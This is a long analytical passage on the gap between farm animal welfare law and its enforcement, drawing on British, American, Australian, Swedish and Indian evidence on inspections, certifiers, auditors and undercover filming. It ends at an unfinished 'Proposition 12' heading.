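A strict welfare code does little for animals if farmers can safely ignore it. The enforcement gap is the difference between what a welfare law requires and what happens on farms. Inspectors may never visit a farm, may visit but miss a breach, or may find one and take no formal action. If they do act, the penalty may be too small to deter farmers. A country with many inspectors can still have a wide gap if they only give advice.

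Britain's cruelty laws have no exemption for customary farming practices, so if British farmers are rarely prosecuted, such an exemption can't be the reason. That makes Britain a fair test of Leahy's argument that weak enforcement matters more than how the statutes are written.

### Britain's figures

The fullest figures come from *The Enforcement Problem*, a series of reports by the Animal Law Foundation, a campaigning charity that sends freedom of information requests to councils and central regulators across the UK and adds up the replies. The numbers are official, but the charity chooses the questions and how to present the answers. The government publishes nothing comparable. The Animal Sentience Committee (2025), the statutory body that reports on ministers' regard for animal welfare, called farm inspections "rare" and found that the public could not follow cases from inspection to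 outcome in any setting. That may improve in 2027, when the government plans to publish the warnings, notices and penalties of all the main enforcers in one annual report (Eagle, 2026, *Livestock*, a minister's answer to a parliamentary question).

Bowles reports that officials inspected 2.2 percent of farms in 2024, that over a quarter of those inspections found breaches, and that 2.2 percent of the confirmed breaches on farms led to a prosecution. Webb (2025), in *Report demands animal law enforcement reform*, puts the share of inspections that found breaches at 28.4 percent, up from 22 percent in 2023. At these rates, inspectors responsible for 10,000 farms would visit 220 in a year, find breaches at about 62, and prosecute one or two. Webb adds that only 54 percent of complaints to councils led to an inspection.

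Accounts of the 2024 report disagree about how often officials take no formal action after finding a breach. According to Webb, no action followed 55.81 percent of the breaches. Bowles, whose organisation wrote the report, says that more than half of local authorities took no formal action even when they had found clear breaches. Her version is probably right, because the foundation's *March 2026 Newsletter* also counts authorities rather than breaches. It reports that 57.14 percent of the authorities in Wales that found non-compliance never took formal action.

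In 2022, 41 percent of the English councils that found a breach on a farm took formal action. But English councils took only 45 formal actions that year, while 926 inspections found a breach, which is about five actions for every hundred such inspections. The two figures can differ this much because a council that finds fifty breaches and issues one notice counts as having acted.

The foundation's 2023 figures allow the same comparison across Great Britain. They cover farms, markets and border posts. "Notices" are formal orders to fix a problem.

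| | Inspections | Inspections that found a breach | Notices | Prosecutions | Formal actions per 100 inspections with a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| England | 4,670 | 795 | 40 | 20 | 8 |
| Wales | 1,543 | 384 | 76 | 11 | 23 |
| Scotland | 2,273 | 469 | 91 | 5 | 20 |

The last column is only a rough guide, because some actions followed complaints or problems in transport, and one case can lead to several actions. Still, Welsh and Scottish councils took formal action at nearly three times the English rate under very similar laws. Much of that difference probably comes from how councils choose to use their powers. Even in Wales, less than 1 percent of the breaches found in the latest data led to prosecution, according to *Wales must confront its animal welfare enforcement problem*, an article by a member of the Welsh parliament (Hedges, 2026).

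### The government's reply

Ministers say the low inspection rate is deliberate. The UK government's *Government response to Animal Sentience Committee* (2025) states that the "vast majority" of owners and keepers follow the law. Eagle (2025), in *Farms and Slaughterhouses*, told Parliament that the Animal and Plant Health Agency has no set proportion of farms to visit and gives priority to cases where it has found significant suffering. The agency made 1,381 visits in 2023, covering 3,001 herds and flocks. Officials who visit a farm for another reason, such as disease control, also deal with any welfare problems they notice.

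The foundation's figures also understate coverage in Great Britain because they count every registered holding, even a field where someone keeps a few sheep as pets, and some businesses have more than one registration. Inspectors therefore probably visit more than 2.2 percent of commercial livestock farms, though the data don't show how many more.

If inspectors choose farms they already suspect, they will find breaches more often than on an average farm. So the 28.4 percent is not an estimate of the share of British farms that break the law, and its rise since 2023 could reflect better targeting instead of worse farming. The government says the agency used to choose some farms at random and now relies on risk alone. This probably helps inspectors find more bad farms per visit, but without a random sample the agency lacks the obvious way to test whether the vast majority of farmers comply.

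### The odds of prosecution

Suppose that inspectors chose farms at random, always noticed a breach, and prosecuted 2.2 percent of the breaches they found. A farm that broke the law all year would then have a yearly chance of prosecution of

0.022 × 0.022 = 0.000484,

or about once in 2,070 years.

Targeting shortens the wait by an amount that depends on how common breaches are. At 2024 rates, inspectors visit and find breaches on 0.284 × 0.022, or 0.625 percent, of all farms each year. If b is the share of all farms in breach, the chance that inspectors visit a given farm in breach that year is 0.00625 ÷ b. If breaches are rarer, the same number of discoveries means that inspectors are reaching a larger share of the farms in breach.

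The economist Gary Becker proposed in 1968 that a potential offender compares the gain from an offence with the penalty multiplied by the chance of receiving it. On that reasoning, only a fine above £1,000 divided by the yearly chance of prosecution will deter a farmer who saves £1,000 a year by breaking a rule. The last column of the table gives that fine.

| Share of all farms in breach | Yearly chance of inspection for a farm in breach | Average wait for a prosecution | Fine needed to deter a £1,000 yearly saving |
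|---|---|---|---|
| 28.4% (no targeting) | 2.2% | 2,070 years | £2.07 million |
| 10% | 6.2% | 730 years | £730,000 |
| 5% | 12.5% | 360 years | £360,000 |
| 1% | 62% | 73 years | £73,000 |

If 95 percent of farms comply, inspectors reach each non-compliant farm about once every eight years, which is a reasonable record for a small inspectorate. The government's defence of targeted inspection is therefore stronger than the 2.2 percent figure suggests. But targeting can't make up for how rarely farms are prosecuted after inspectors find a breach. Even if inspectors visited every offending farm every year, each would be prosecuted only once every 45 years on average.

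English courts have to consider what an offender can pay, so none would fine a small farm £2 million for breaking the law to save £1,000. Raising fines is therefore a poor substitute for making a penalty more likely.

The calculation treats all breaches alike, but a farmer who lets cattle starve is much more likely to be prosecuted than one who gives pigs slightly too little room. Courts can also ban a convicted farmer from keeping animals, which may frighten farmers more than any fine. Many farmers would look after their animals properly even if there were no inspectors. The odds matter most for breaches that save money and that farmers don't consider cruel.

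### Warnings, notices and lost subsidies

Officials usually act without prosecuting. Inspectors give advice and send warning letters, which the foundation doesn't count as formal actions, and councils issue notices far more often than they prosecute. If notices are included and the 2023 rate of about 15 formal actions per hundred inspections with a breach applies, the average wait for a formal sanction falls to about 310 years with random inspection. It falls to about 54 years if 5 percent of farms are in breach and inspectors target them.

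A notice can help animals much sooner than a trial would, but it is a weak deterrent because it usually requires only what the law already required. A farmer who puts off buying proper bedding until he gets a notice keeps the money he saved by waiting.

Financial penalties without a trial avoid that problem. Since 1 January 2024, according to the UK government, English enforcers have been able to issue penalty notices of up to £5,000 for many breaches of animal health and welfare law. In the EU, governments can also cut the subsidies of farmers who break certain welfare rules. England did this too until the end of 2023.

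In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite made a respectable case that regulators should begin with persuasion and move up through warnings to severe penalties if a business does not respond. On this view, a low prosecution rate can be a sign of success, because most people fix a problem when an official points it out. But the approach depends on farmers believing that they will eventually face severe penalties if they don't fix the problem.

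In 2022, the Animal and Plant Health Agency found breaches in 222 farm inspections in England and served 30 improvement notices. In 2023, it found breaches in nearly twice as many inspections, 438, but served only 18 notices. It began no prosecutions in either year and referred no cases to the Crown Prosecution Service. The government says the agency doesn't formally investigate offences or prepare cases for court, but gives its evidence to councils. A farmer who ignores the agency's advice therefore faces prosecution only if a council, which has its own budget, decides to take up the case.

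### Slaughterhouses, where inspectors are always present

Food Standards Agency officials are present whenever an approved slaughterhouse in England or Wales is operating, so a shortage of inspections can't explain a low rate of prosecution there. The agency recorded 3,843 instances of non-compliance in 2023, including some that began on farms or in transport, and referred 28 of them (0.73 percent) for further investigation. The government says compliance in slaughterhouses is very high. Constant inspection will also find many minor faults that an occasional visitor would miss.

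The Food Standards Agency's *Annual animal welfare report 2025/26* lists 159 written advice and warning letters, 19 enforcement notices and 14 referrals for possible prosecution. The agency also suspended the certificates of 37 slaughterers and revoked another eight. A slaughterer can't legally do the job without a certificate, so suspension or revocation is probably a stronger deterrent than a letter to the company.

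Northern Ireland's agriculture department is much readier to prosecute. In 2022 it oversaw 19 slaughterhouses and brought 15 prosecutions against slaughterhouses. The Food Standards Agency referred five potential prosecutions that year, from more than 200 slaughterhouses in England and Wales. The two regulators probably have different policies on when to prosecute. Conditions may also have been worse in Northern Ireland, but they seem unlikely to have been bad enough to explain so large a difference.

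Inspectors at slaughterhouses also find evidence of what happened earlier in an animal's life. The Food Standards Agency's *Analysis of welfare trends for major and critical non-compliances* (2025) counts 1,051 serious cases on farms in the year to March 2025, 43 percent more than the year before. A slaughterhouse vet can find an untreated injury that no official saw on the farm, but can't tell how much room a pig had there. Animals that die on the farm never reach the slaughterhouse.

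### Tail docking and other tolerated breaches

Some breaches are so common that inspectors could find them easily. Pigs in bare or crowded pens often bite each other's tails, and farmers prevent this by cutting off part of the tail, usually within a few days of birth and without pain relief. EU law has prohibited routine tail docking since the 1990s, and Britain kept the rule when it left the EU. England's official pig code states that "routine tail docking is not permitted". Farmers may dock tails only if there is evidence of tail injuries and they have already tried to prevent biting by improving the pigs' conditions.

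According to data that the foundation cites for 2013 to 2017, 71 percent of British pigs had docked tails. Campaign groups that investigated pig farms between 2016 and 2021 found docking on 85 percent of them. *The Enforcement Problem* (2024), a web page from the foundation, combines these figures into a claim that 71 to 85 percent of pigs lose their tails, but the higher figure is a share of farms, and campaigners may have picked farms where they expected trouble. Some docking will have been legal under the exception, but farms could hardly have been using it only as a last resort if 71 percent of pigs were docked.

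The problem extends beyond Britain. In 2018 the European Court of Auditors, which audits the EU's spending, named routine tail docking as one of the areas where compliance with welfare law remained weak. Farms can comply, since Sweden and Finland ban docking altogether and still produce pork.

The exception makes the rule on tail docking harder to enforce. An inspector can see that a pig has no tail, but a prosecutor would have to prove that the farmer had no evidence of biting or had not tried hard enough to prevent it. A farmer who keeps pigs in poor conditions can easily find bitten tails to use as evidence. The inspector then has to judge whether the farmer provided enough straw and space before docking, and the farmer is likely to dispute that judgment.

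A prosecutor would also have to explain why one farmer was in court for something most of the industry does. Nobody enforces the rule, so pig farmers have much the same protection that an exemption for customary practices would give them.

Official guidance can have a similar effect. When transport rules still prohibited lifting chickens by the legs, Defra's codes for meat chickens and laying hens expressly permitted it. An inspector could hardly punish a catching crew for breaking the law by following official guidance. According to the foundation, Scotland has no official guidance that adequately explains to fish farmers how to meet their legal duties, so the industry relies on a code it wrote itself. The foundation also says that, by February 2024, nobody had ever brought a prosecution or issued a formal notice over the welfare of Scotland's farmed fish.

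### Why inspectors hold back

The plainest reason is money. Councils pay for welfare enforcement from the same budgets as social care and housing, and Bowles says that animal welfare often loses out to them. Seizing farm animals is especially expensive because, as the Animal Sentience Committee explains, a council must house and feed them until the case and any appeal are over. It can't sell or slaughter them to recover the cost until a court orders a transfer of ownership. A council that seized 200 neglected cattle could have to feed them for many months before a trial. Councils can therefore be least able to afford to act on the worst cases of neglect on large farms.

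Few officials specialise in this work. The foundation counts roughly one council inspector for every 880 farms in Great Britain, and that includes staff who spend most of their time on other duties. One Welsh authority has 17 officers who can inspect farms, but one of them makes most of the visits. The committee also found that councils set no clear training requirements for much of this work. An inspector who isn't sure whether a lame flock meets the legal test for unnecessary suffering will understandably prefer to give advice.

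In Ontario, a dedicated provincial service has enforced the animal welfare law since 2020. The province's auditor general, Shelley Spence, reported in December 2026 that nearly half of the service's 113 inspectors had more than 300 cases a year, above its internal limit of 200, according to CityNews' *Ontario's Animal Welfare Services overworked and underfunded, auditor finds* (2026). Inspectors put new cases first to get animals out of distress, and often had no time left to lay charges. The investigation of the Marineland animal park alone took 286 visits and cost $2.4 million.

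Only 16 percent of the charges that inspectors laid over two years led to a penalty, and the ministry had not looked into why, according to Western Standard's *Auditor general finds animal welfare inspectors overworked*. Spence said that individual inspectors decide whether to do the extra work a prosecution requires. Five inspectors make visits without waiting for a complaint. In 2024 and 2025 they made about 315 of these visits, mostly to pet shops, which the service considers low risk, and none to farms, which it considers higher risk. So a specialist service solves some of the problems that British councils have, but it can still neglect farms if it is short of staff and nobody directs its work.

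Inspectors may also have personal reasons to advise farmers rather than prosecute them. A vet who visits the same farms for years depends on farmers to answer questions honestly and report disease early, and a prosecution could end that cooperation. In such a case, advice may also be better for the animals, if the farmer follows it.

### State laws in the United States

American states have passed many farm welfare laws in the past 25 years, often after ballot campaigns. The Animal Welfare Institute's *New Research* (2025) counts 44 measures that protect farm animals in 18 states, and reports that states do little to enforce them.

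The Institute asked states for their enforcement records. Faunalytics' *An Analysis Of State Enforcement Of Farmed Animal Welfare Laws*, which summarises the Institute's research, reports that Kentucky produced none, although its statute clearly requires enforcement. In Indiana, the state animal health board investigates possible violations, but law enforcement decides whether anyone has broken the cruelty statute.

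In states that have set minimum standards of care, officials generally investigate only after someone complains. Most complaints were about cattle, goats and sheep that people could see outdoors, and most investigations were of "hobby" farms with fewer than 100 animals. State agencies very rarely investigated large commercial farms.

This pattern is weak evidence of where animals suffer most. Neighbours can see a thin horse from the road but not 20,000 hens in a closed shed. In Britain, the Animal Sentience Committee rates the chance that an outsider will detect a problem as very low for farm animals kept indoors. Complaints therefore direct inspectors towards smallholders, and a risk-based system that uses complaints to judge risk will have the same bias. Undercover filming by campaigners and audits by retailers fill some of this gap, though both have problems.

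### Two inspectorates at Ridglan Farms

A clean inspection is not always good evidence that a site is well run. Ridglan Farms in Wisconsin bred beagles for biomedical research. The federal Animal Welfare Act covers such dogs, so both state and federal officials inspected the site.

Wisconsin's agriculture department investigated Ridglan between 2024 and 2025 and identified 494 violations, according to CBS News' *Thousands of beagles bred for research get a new life*. Federal inspectors had cited four violations at the breeding facility and two at the research facility over the previous decade, and classified none as critical. In January 2025 a county judge found probable cause that Ridglan had committed crimes under the state's cruelty laws, and appointed a special prosecutor. Ridglan agreed in a settlement to give up its state licence to sell dogs to avoid prosecution. Rescue groups later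 took more than 2,000 beagles.

Ridglan denies breaking any state or federal law, and no court tried the allegations. The two totals may also measure different things. State and federal rules differ, and an investigator who counts a fault once per dog will reach a much larger number than one who counts it once per visit. But differences in counting are unlikely to explain the whole gap between 494 and six.

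Ridglan defended itself by pointing out that federal inspectors had found only non-critical issues. Lenient inspections can therefore do more harm than no inspections, because they give the keeper an official record to cite when someone else finds a problem.

For three decades, the US Department of Agriculture's inspector general has criticised the department's oversight of dog breeders. The latest audit, in 2025, concluded that inconsistent and late inspections may have contributed to breeders' continued violations. The ASPCA (2026), an American animal charity, analysed the department's records and counted 680 violations at licensed dog dealers in 2025, none of which led to a penalty or other enforcement action. It adds that dealers turned inspectors away more than 150 times. Faunalytics' *Trends In Animal Welfare Act Enforcement In The United States* reports that the department has not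 fined any research facility since SEC v. Jarkesy, a 2024 Supreme Court ruling that limited federal agencies' power to impose fines without a jury trial.

The department says it is carrying out the inspector general's latest recommendations and working with the states. Mondaq's *Federal Agencies Ordered To Prioritize Animal Welfare Enforcement* reports that in 2026 four federal departments announced a joint effort to enforce the Animal Welfare Act more strictly, beginning with dog breeders. This could make a real difference to dogs, but it won't help pigs or chickens on farms, because the Act excludes them.

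### Does anyone have to enforce the law?

When campaigners complain that officials have ignored a breach, the officials can often answer that the law allows them to ignore it, and American courts usually accept this. In Heckler v. Chaney (1985), prisoners on death row asked the Food and Drug Administration to stop states from carrying out lethal injections with drugs it had not approved for that purpose. The agency refused, and the Supreme Court held that courts should generally presume they can't review a decision not to enforce. The Court reasoned that an agency has to consider whether it would win the case and whether its money would do more good elsewhere, and that judges are poorly placed to make those choices. It added that an agency that declines to act does not normally use its coercive power over anyone.

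Inspectors need some discretion. If they had to prosecute every breach, they would spend much of their time in court over minor ones such as late paperwork, and farmers would be less open with them. But the Court's point about coercion is weaker when the law protects someone under another's control. An agency that decides not to act against a farmer doesn't coerce the farmer, but it leaves the animals in the conditions the law was meant to prevent.

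Congress can limit the presumption by writing a statute that tells an agency when it must act. The Court also left open whether judges could intervene if an agency adopted a policy so extreme that it amounted to abandoning its legal duties. Campaigners would struggle to prove such a policy from a low number of prosecutions, because an agency can nearly always point to some advice it gave or a few warning letters it sent.

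British councils have no duty to enforce farm welfare law. The Animal Sentience Committee recommended a central body to direct enforcement and a minimum level of resources for it. The government rejected both, saying a new organisation would be costly and slow to set up, and that limited money was better spent on improving compliance. But it intends to audit how councils carry out their responsibilities.

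Bowles calls the result "quiet deregulation". Councils can choose never to prosecute tail docking without announcing it, whereas ministers had to amend the regulations openly before catching crews could lawfully lift chickens by the legs.

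## Reforms meant to make oversight independent of producers

Farmers have little to fear from inspectors who rarely visit and hardly ever prosecute. Reformers have therefore tried to give the job of writing standards, checking compliance or punishing violations to people with less at stake in livestock farming, such as charities, outside auditors, separate agencies and voters. Few of these reforms have moved all three jobs, and producers have often used the ones they kept to weaken the reform.

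### RSPCA Assured

RSPCA Assured is a British food label that the RSPCA launched in 1994 under the name Freedom Food. The charity writes the standards and the scheme's assessors check farms against them, so members control neither the standards nor the inspections. The label covers about a quarter of British pigs, according to The Independent's *‘Outdoor-bred’ RSPCA Assured pigs found ‘suffering and lame’ in farm barns*.

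Because farmers don't write the standards, the charity can tighten them quickly. FarmingUK's *RSPCA Assured tightens dairy welfare rules in major standards overhaul* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the charity gave dairy farmers three months' notice of new rules. Adult cattle must have access to pasture for at least four hours a day on at least 120 days a year, with exceptions for bad weather and veterinary advice. Farmers must give pain relief for lameness and assisted calving, and may not use collars that use electric shocks to keep cattle inside a virtual fence. Canadian pig producers, by contrast, had ten years to move sows out of stalls and then took another five. The comparison makes the charity look somewhat better than it should, because new barns cost far more than grazing and dairy farmers who dislike the charity's rules can leave the scheme.

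When M&S became the first supermarket to sell the scheme's milk, assessors checked each of its 37 dairy farms against 332 standards. Farmers Weekly's *M&S becomes first supermarket to sell RSPCA Assured milk* reports that the farms failed two standards on average, and that 14 met them all. The farms corrected every fault within weeks. Assessors were to return every year, and RSPCA officers were also to make unannounced visits. This is a much closer check than most British farms get from the state. But workers are unlikely to hit a cow in front of an assessor, so visits are better at checking things like the size of a water trough than how workers treat the animals.

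### The Gloucestershire dairy farm

In October 2026 campaigners' footage from Two Pools Farm in Gloucestershire, a former member of the scheme, became public. The farm had won awards and supplied M&S and the dairy company Müller. Plant Based News' *Workers 'Hit, Drag, And Swear' At Cows On Award-Winning UK Dairy Farm* reports that For All Animals, a coalition of 14 organisations, counted more than 700 incidents, including shouting as well as blows, over three days in November 2025. The footage reportedly shows workers kicking and dragging animals and leaving newborn calves without food for long periods. Moskovsky Komsomolets, a Russian newspaper that relayed the British coverage, puts the period at four days and adds that workers hit calves with ropes, brooms, feeding tubes and telephones.

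An inspector visited for ten minutes during the filming, a few hours after workers had kicked two-day-old calves and used a loader to take away a dead one. According to the campaigners, the inspector did not enter any pens or examine any calves, and a worker struck a calf repeatedly in the face less than a minute after the inspector left.

The farm's owner, Mike King, said that the behaviour had shocked him, that he had dealt with it fully at the time, that the people involved had left, and that he had improved training and supervision. But the campaigners also had footage from February 2026 that they said showed a calf suffocating after workers left it in distress for 38 minutes. The charity said the farm had been a member from 2019 to December 2025, and that it would have suspended the farm at once if anyone had told it about the abuse then. It held the farm responsible. The Animal and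 Plant Health Agency said it had visited unannounced and found that the farm complied with the law. M&S stopped buying the farm's milk.

These replies come through a translation with at least one error, since Moskovsky Komsomolets attributes a remark about having 4,000 members to the government agency when it must have come from the label. The agency's clean inspection is also weak evidence of what happened in November 2025, especially if inspectors came after the workers had left.

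The ten-minute visit that campaigners used to question RSPCA Assured is better evidence about M&S's checks, because the inspector was checking the supermarket's welfare standards. The case still counts against the label, because the farm was a member when the campaigners filmed there in November and, by its own account, the charity learned what was happening from someone else.

### When the farm pays for the inspection

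Farms pay to belong to RSPCA Assured, and companies need a licence to use its logo. RSPCA Assured's *Reviews and sanctions* also requires a farm that breaks the standards to pay for any extra inspections. Charging the offender is fair, but a certifier that depends on membership loses income when it expels a farm, and its supermarket partners lose a supplier. Even an honest person deciding whether rough handling was one worker's fault or the farm's usual practice therefore has a reason to blame the worker.

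The scheme has some protection against this. Its certification follows an international standard for certifiers, and RSPCA Assured says the UK's national accreditation body assesses it twice a year, once on how competently it inspects and once on how it administers certification. These reviews can show that a certifier is ignoring its own procedure, but they are less likely to show that the procedure misses abuse.

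A charity that certifies farms also has a reputation to lose, which gives it a good reason to inspect carefully. After a series of undercover films in 2024, the musician Brian May resigned as an RSPCA vice-president and the broadcaster Chris Packham resigned as president. The Grocer reports that Packham called the label a "millstone" around the charity's neck. But once a scandal breaks, the certifier and the farm both benefit if the public believes the abuse was exceptional.

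The Los Angeles Times' *Footage shows Central Valley dairy workers kicking young calves* (2026) describes an American case of this kind. Activists flew a drone over the Agresti Calf Ranch in California, which the American Humane Society certifies, and filmed workers kicking and punching calves. The ranch belongs to the owners of Double D Dairy, which supplies 10 to 15 percent of the milk for the Clover Sonoma brand. Clover stopped taking the dairy's milk and began an audit, then started buying again after it and the certifier concluded that the mistreatment was "an isolated issue". They may have been right, but neither was neutral, because both had endorsed the farm's standards.

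A farm can also escape a private certifier by leaving its scheme. Activists filmed sick pigs in a crowded, dirty hospital pen at a pig farm, apparently the one in Herefordshire that The Independent had covered. A former pig vet who saw the footage thought some of the pigs should have been put down weeks earlier. The industry replied that they were isolated and on medication under a vet's advice. According to RSPCA Assured's *Pig farm investigation* (February 2026), an investigator arrived unannounced within 24 hours of receiving the footage and found clean, active pigs with plenty of straw. The scheme still issued a formal warning and planned another unannounced visit within six months. The producer group then cancelled the farm's membership, so the scheme lost its right to make that visit.

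### The Gujarat audit experiment

The best evidence on whether it matters who pays an auditor comes from factories. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a test of a different way of paying for pollution audits in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

Since 1996 a court order had required the dirtier plants there to submit yearly audits. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, as farms do in many private schemes. An audit firm could serve the same plant for only three consecutive years, and the regulator could withdraw the licence of any firm that filed false reports. Yet plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, often less than the measurements alone would have cost, which suggests that some auditors didn't take the measurements.

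The researchers worked with the state regulator and included all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They put 233 plants into the reformed system and left the other 240 under the old one. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant could not choose another.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
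- Engineering colleges re-measured a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

To score accuracy, the researchers divided the gap between the auditor's reading and the re-check for each pollutant by the standard deviation of the re-checks, a measure of how widely they vary. They averaged these scaled gaps separately for water and air, then averaged the two results. An auditor whose readings all matched the re-checks would score zero.

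Under the old system, 29 percent of readings falsely showed a plant meeting the pollution standard. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit, where they would attract less attention than implausibly clean ones. Auditors under the reform were 80 percent less likely to file a false pass, which brings the rate down to about 6 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more honestly when the plant couldn't hire or dismiss it.

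Plants in the reformed group also polluted less, with average emissions 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of the other plants about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

Because every reformed plant got all four parts, the experiment can't show which mattered most, though bonuses for accuracy do seem to have helped in the second year. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Higher fees alone wouldn't stop a plant from bribing its auditor, and re-checks alone would leave lenient auditors with more customers. An auditor nobody can dismiss may still skip the measurements if the fee doesn't cover them.

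### Could the same reform work on farms?

The finding about auditors probably applies to farms, because it doesn't depend on anything specific to pollution. It suggests that changing who hires inspectors would do more good than replacing careless ones. A farm label could copy the method by collecting a levy from supermarkets, assigning assessors at random, and sending a second vet to repeat a fifth of the visits.

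But the second vet could only check things that last. Floor space, bedding, lameness and old injuries will be much the same a week later, but a blow to a calf's face will often leave nothing to measure. If bonuses depended on re-checks, assessors might also focus on what the second vet could verify and pay less attention to how workers treat the animals.

Plants could still prepare for visits under the reform, because auditors in both groups arranged their dates in advance. A plant could run its filters for the day, much as a farm can remove a dead calf before an inspection. Under either system, about 30 percent of plants submitted no audit in a typical year.

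The fall in pollution depended on a regulator with real power. The researchers matched 8,627 official inspections of the plants in the study between 2008 and 2011 with 4,269 later actions, which ranged from warning letters to orders to cut off the electricity. An honest audit of a British pig farm would go to a labelling scheme that the farm can leave, or to a council that may not act. The auditors in Gujarat also measured pollution against limits set by the state. More honest auditing of a producer-written code would only show more reliably whether farms were following the producers' rules.

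### Undercover filming

Keepers have no control over checks made with hidden cameras, because they don't know that anyone is watching. Such cameras have exposed abuse in places that official inspectors were already visiting. In 2008 the Humane Society of the United States released footage from a Californian slaughterhouse that had federal inspectors on site. It showed workers using forklifts to move cows that could not stand. The plant recalled 143 million pounds of beef, and USDA later closed a loophole that had let some such cattle go to slaughter.

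When British farms are punished over footage of their animals, the punishment usually comes from a buyer. FarmingUK's *Arla and Tesco suspend dairy farms after shocking welfare allegations* (2026) reports on footage that the campaign group Animal Justice Project gathered over a year from farms supplying Arla, a large dairy co-operative. The group filmed secretly at ten farms and visited six more on a public open day. Jenny Mace, an animal welfare specialist commissioned by the group, identified 360 potential breaches of the law or of industry standards, including 50 cases of serious lameness. No court or regulator has confirmed the breaches, but Arla confirmed that behaviour had fallen below its standards. It stopped collecting milk from several farms, made yearly training compulsory and promised more unannounced audits.

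A buyer can do this within days and without proving a crime, but the penalty may be short. After activists filmed workers beating cows at a Cornish farm that supplied milk for Cathedral City cheese, the dairy company Saputo suspended the farm for two weeks. The farm then got cameras and anger-management training. The Independent's *RSPCA slams violent attacks on cows at Cathedral City cheese farms* reports that the company also warned its farmers to look out for strangers and not talk to them.

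Campaigners choose where to film and what to publish, so their footage can prove that abuse happened on a farm but not how common it is. RSPCA Assured says activists have filmed on only "a handful" of its members' farms. Mace also assessed the footage from the Cornish farm and commented on the Gloucestershire case, so the figures in different exposés partly reflect one person's judgement. Red Tractor, the main British farm assurance scheme, objected to the editing of the Arla footage and asked when and where the incidents took place, details an investigator would need.

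Another fair complaint is that activists delay reporting what they film. The pig farm activists filmed one injured animal getting worse over six weeks. If they had reported the injury on the first day, someone might have treated it. But a company can dismiss a single day's film as an isolated lapse, and recording a pattern takes time.

### "Ag-gag" laws

Several American states have made this kind of filming a crime, under statutes that critics call "ag-gag" laws. Kansas, Montana and North Dakota passed early versions around 1990, and Iowa, Utah, Missouri and Idaho followed between 2012 and 2014. Some ban recording on a farm without the owner's consent, and others ban lying to get a job there, which is how most American investigators get in. Missouri instead requires farm workers who record suspected abuse to give the recording to the police within 24 hours. That could help animals sooner,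 but it also ends an investigation before anyone can show a pattern of abuse.

Idaho passed its law after Mercy For Animals released footage from a large dairy. The Idaho Dairymen's Association drafted the bill. Offenders faced up to a year in jail, twice the maximum for a first animal cruelty conviction. Supporters said the law protected farmers' privacy and property, and farmers have a legitimate interest in keeping out people who lie about who they are. But trespass and fraud were already illegal, and the law singled out agriculture.

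Federal courts have struck down much of this legislation as a violation of free speech. A district court struck down Utah's law in 2017. In 2018 an appeals court rejected Idaho's ban on recording and its ban on lying to enter a farm, but upheld the ban on lying to get a job with intent to harm the employer. Other appeals courts ruled against Kansas in 2021 and North Carolina in 2023, though the North Carolina ruling applied only where the law restricted newsgathering. The Supreme Court declined to hear either state's appeal.

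Iowa has had more success defending its limits on undercover farm investigations. It rewrote its law after losing in court, and in 2021 and 2024 the appeals court for its region upheld bans on entering a farm by deception and on recording while trespassing. Iowa raises more pigs than any other state, so these rulings leave investigators at risk of prosecution where a large share of the pig industry operates.

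### Cameras in slaughterhouses

Since 2018, England has required slaughterhouses to film every area with live animals, keep the footage for 90 days and let official vets see it. Scotland followed in 2021 and Wales in 2024. Before the English rule, the Food Standards Agency found that roughly half of red meat plants had some cameras for welfare purposes, but operators could choose where to put them and whether to show anyone the footage.

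The rule moves part of the checking to the state, because the operator can no longer refuse to hand over the footage, but the operator still owns and runs the cameras. The rule doesn't require anyone to watch the footage live, and an official who doesn't know about an incident has to find it in thousands of hours of film. The cameras are probably most useful for settling disputes about reported incidents and for deterring workers who think an official might look.

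The cameras' effect is hard to measure. England's rule applied to every plant at about the same time, which left none for comparison. Recorded offences could also rise because cameras catch more of them, even if workers behave better. Comparing England with Wales between 2018 and 2024 would avoid the first problem but not the second, and many Welsh plants had already installed cameras voluntarily.

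Farms have no such requirement, but some are installing cameras anyway. FarmingUK's *AI welfare cameras rolled out across 46 M&S dairy farms* (2026) describes a system that uses AI to track how well cows walk, which farmers can use to catch lameness early, when it is easier to treat. This could help many cows, but the farmers use the system to monitor their own herds, so it doesn't give outsiders an independent check on them.

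### Separate public bodies

A government can also move responsibility for animal welfare out of the ministry that promotes farming. Australia partly did so after a crew member filmed sheep dying of heat on the Awassi Express, a ship carrying them from Fremantle to the Middle East. About 2,400 sheep died on one voyage in August 2017. The agriculture department, which regulated the trade, knew about the deaths, but serious reform began only after the footage was shown on television in April 2018.

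The government asked Philip Moss, a former head of the country's law enforcement integrity commission, to review the department. He found that the department's emphasis on helping trade and reducing regulation had damaged its work as a regulator. He made 31 recommendations, including a new animal welfare branch in the department and an inspector-general outside it.

Parliament created the inspector-general in 2019 and later widened the role. The office reviews how the department regulates live exports and publishes the results, but it can't cancel an exporter's licence or overturn a decision, and it relies on the department's staff. Its reviews make poor regulation harder to hide, but only the department or a minister can correct it. The biggest change for sheep came from Parliament, which voted in 2024 to end their export by sea from May 2028.

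Sweden went further in 2004, when a Social Democratic government moved animal welfare from the Board of Agriculture to a new agency, Djurskyddsmyndigheten, which wrote detailed rules and guided the municipalities that inspected farms. A centre-right coalition won the 2006 election and closed the agency in mid-2007, returning its work to the Board. The government defended the change as a way to make administration more efficient. Combining the two bodies may well have saved money, but it also restored the conflict of interest that the agency had removed.

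Sweden's animal welfare agency lasted three and a half years, which is too short to tell whether it made animals better off. Sweden's strict rules, such as its ban on tail docking, don't depend on a separate agency. The main lesson is probably that such a body is easy to abolish, because farmers notice its costs immediately while most voters never learn that it exists.

Britain's Animal Sentience Committee has much less power than either body. Its role is advisory, and ministers appoint its members. It can't write standards, inspect farms or punish anyone, so it takes none of these three functions from keepers. But it can make ministers explain themselves. The government gave its fullest defence of its low inspection rate in its reply to the committee's report on enforcement.

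### Proposition 12

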